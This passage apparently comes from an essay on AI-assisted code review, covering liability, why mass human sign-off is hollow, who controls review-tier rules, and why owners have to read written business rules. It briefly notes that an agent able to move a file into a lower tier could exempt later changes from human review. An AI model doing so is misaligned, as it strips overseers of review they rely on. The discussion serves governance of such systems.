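Practitioners raised the question of responsibility before Monperrus wrote his paper. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), several survey participants expected human review to remain essential, and some mentioned legal liability, including lawsuits against the company that develops the code. Monperrus replies that ethical scrutiny belongs in the requirements and in monitoring after deployment, and that companies can govern AI review as they govern other automated checks.

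An approval means little if the person who gave it had no time to judge the change. Someone who signed off all 30,000 changes in an eight-hour day would have less than a second for each. People can more realistically take responsibility for the rules that determine which code needs human approval, how large the sample is, and who may change either. Those decisions are few enough to review properly. They need the same protection as an approval, because an agent that can move a file into a lower tier can exempt every later change to that file from human review.

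#### Intent

Monperrus also makes an exception for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". That exception may cover more changes than he suggests, because missing knowledge of the project, such as unwritten business rules, was the most common reason Rahman's respondents gave for finding AI-written changes hard to approve.

A team can reduce the number of changes a person has to review by writing its rules down. If a shop records that nobody gets a refund on opened headphones, an AI reviewer can check every later change against that rule. But the reviewer can't tell whether the rule is what the shop wants. If a coding agent writes both the rule and the code, the code may follow the rule even though both contradict what the owner wants. The owner therefore has to read the rule before the AI reviewer starts to enforce it.
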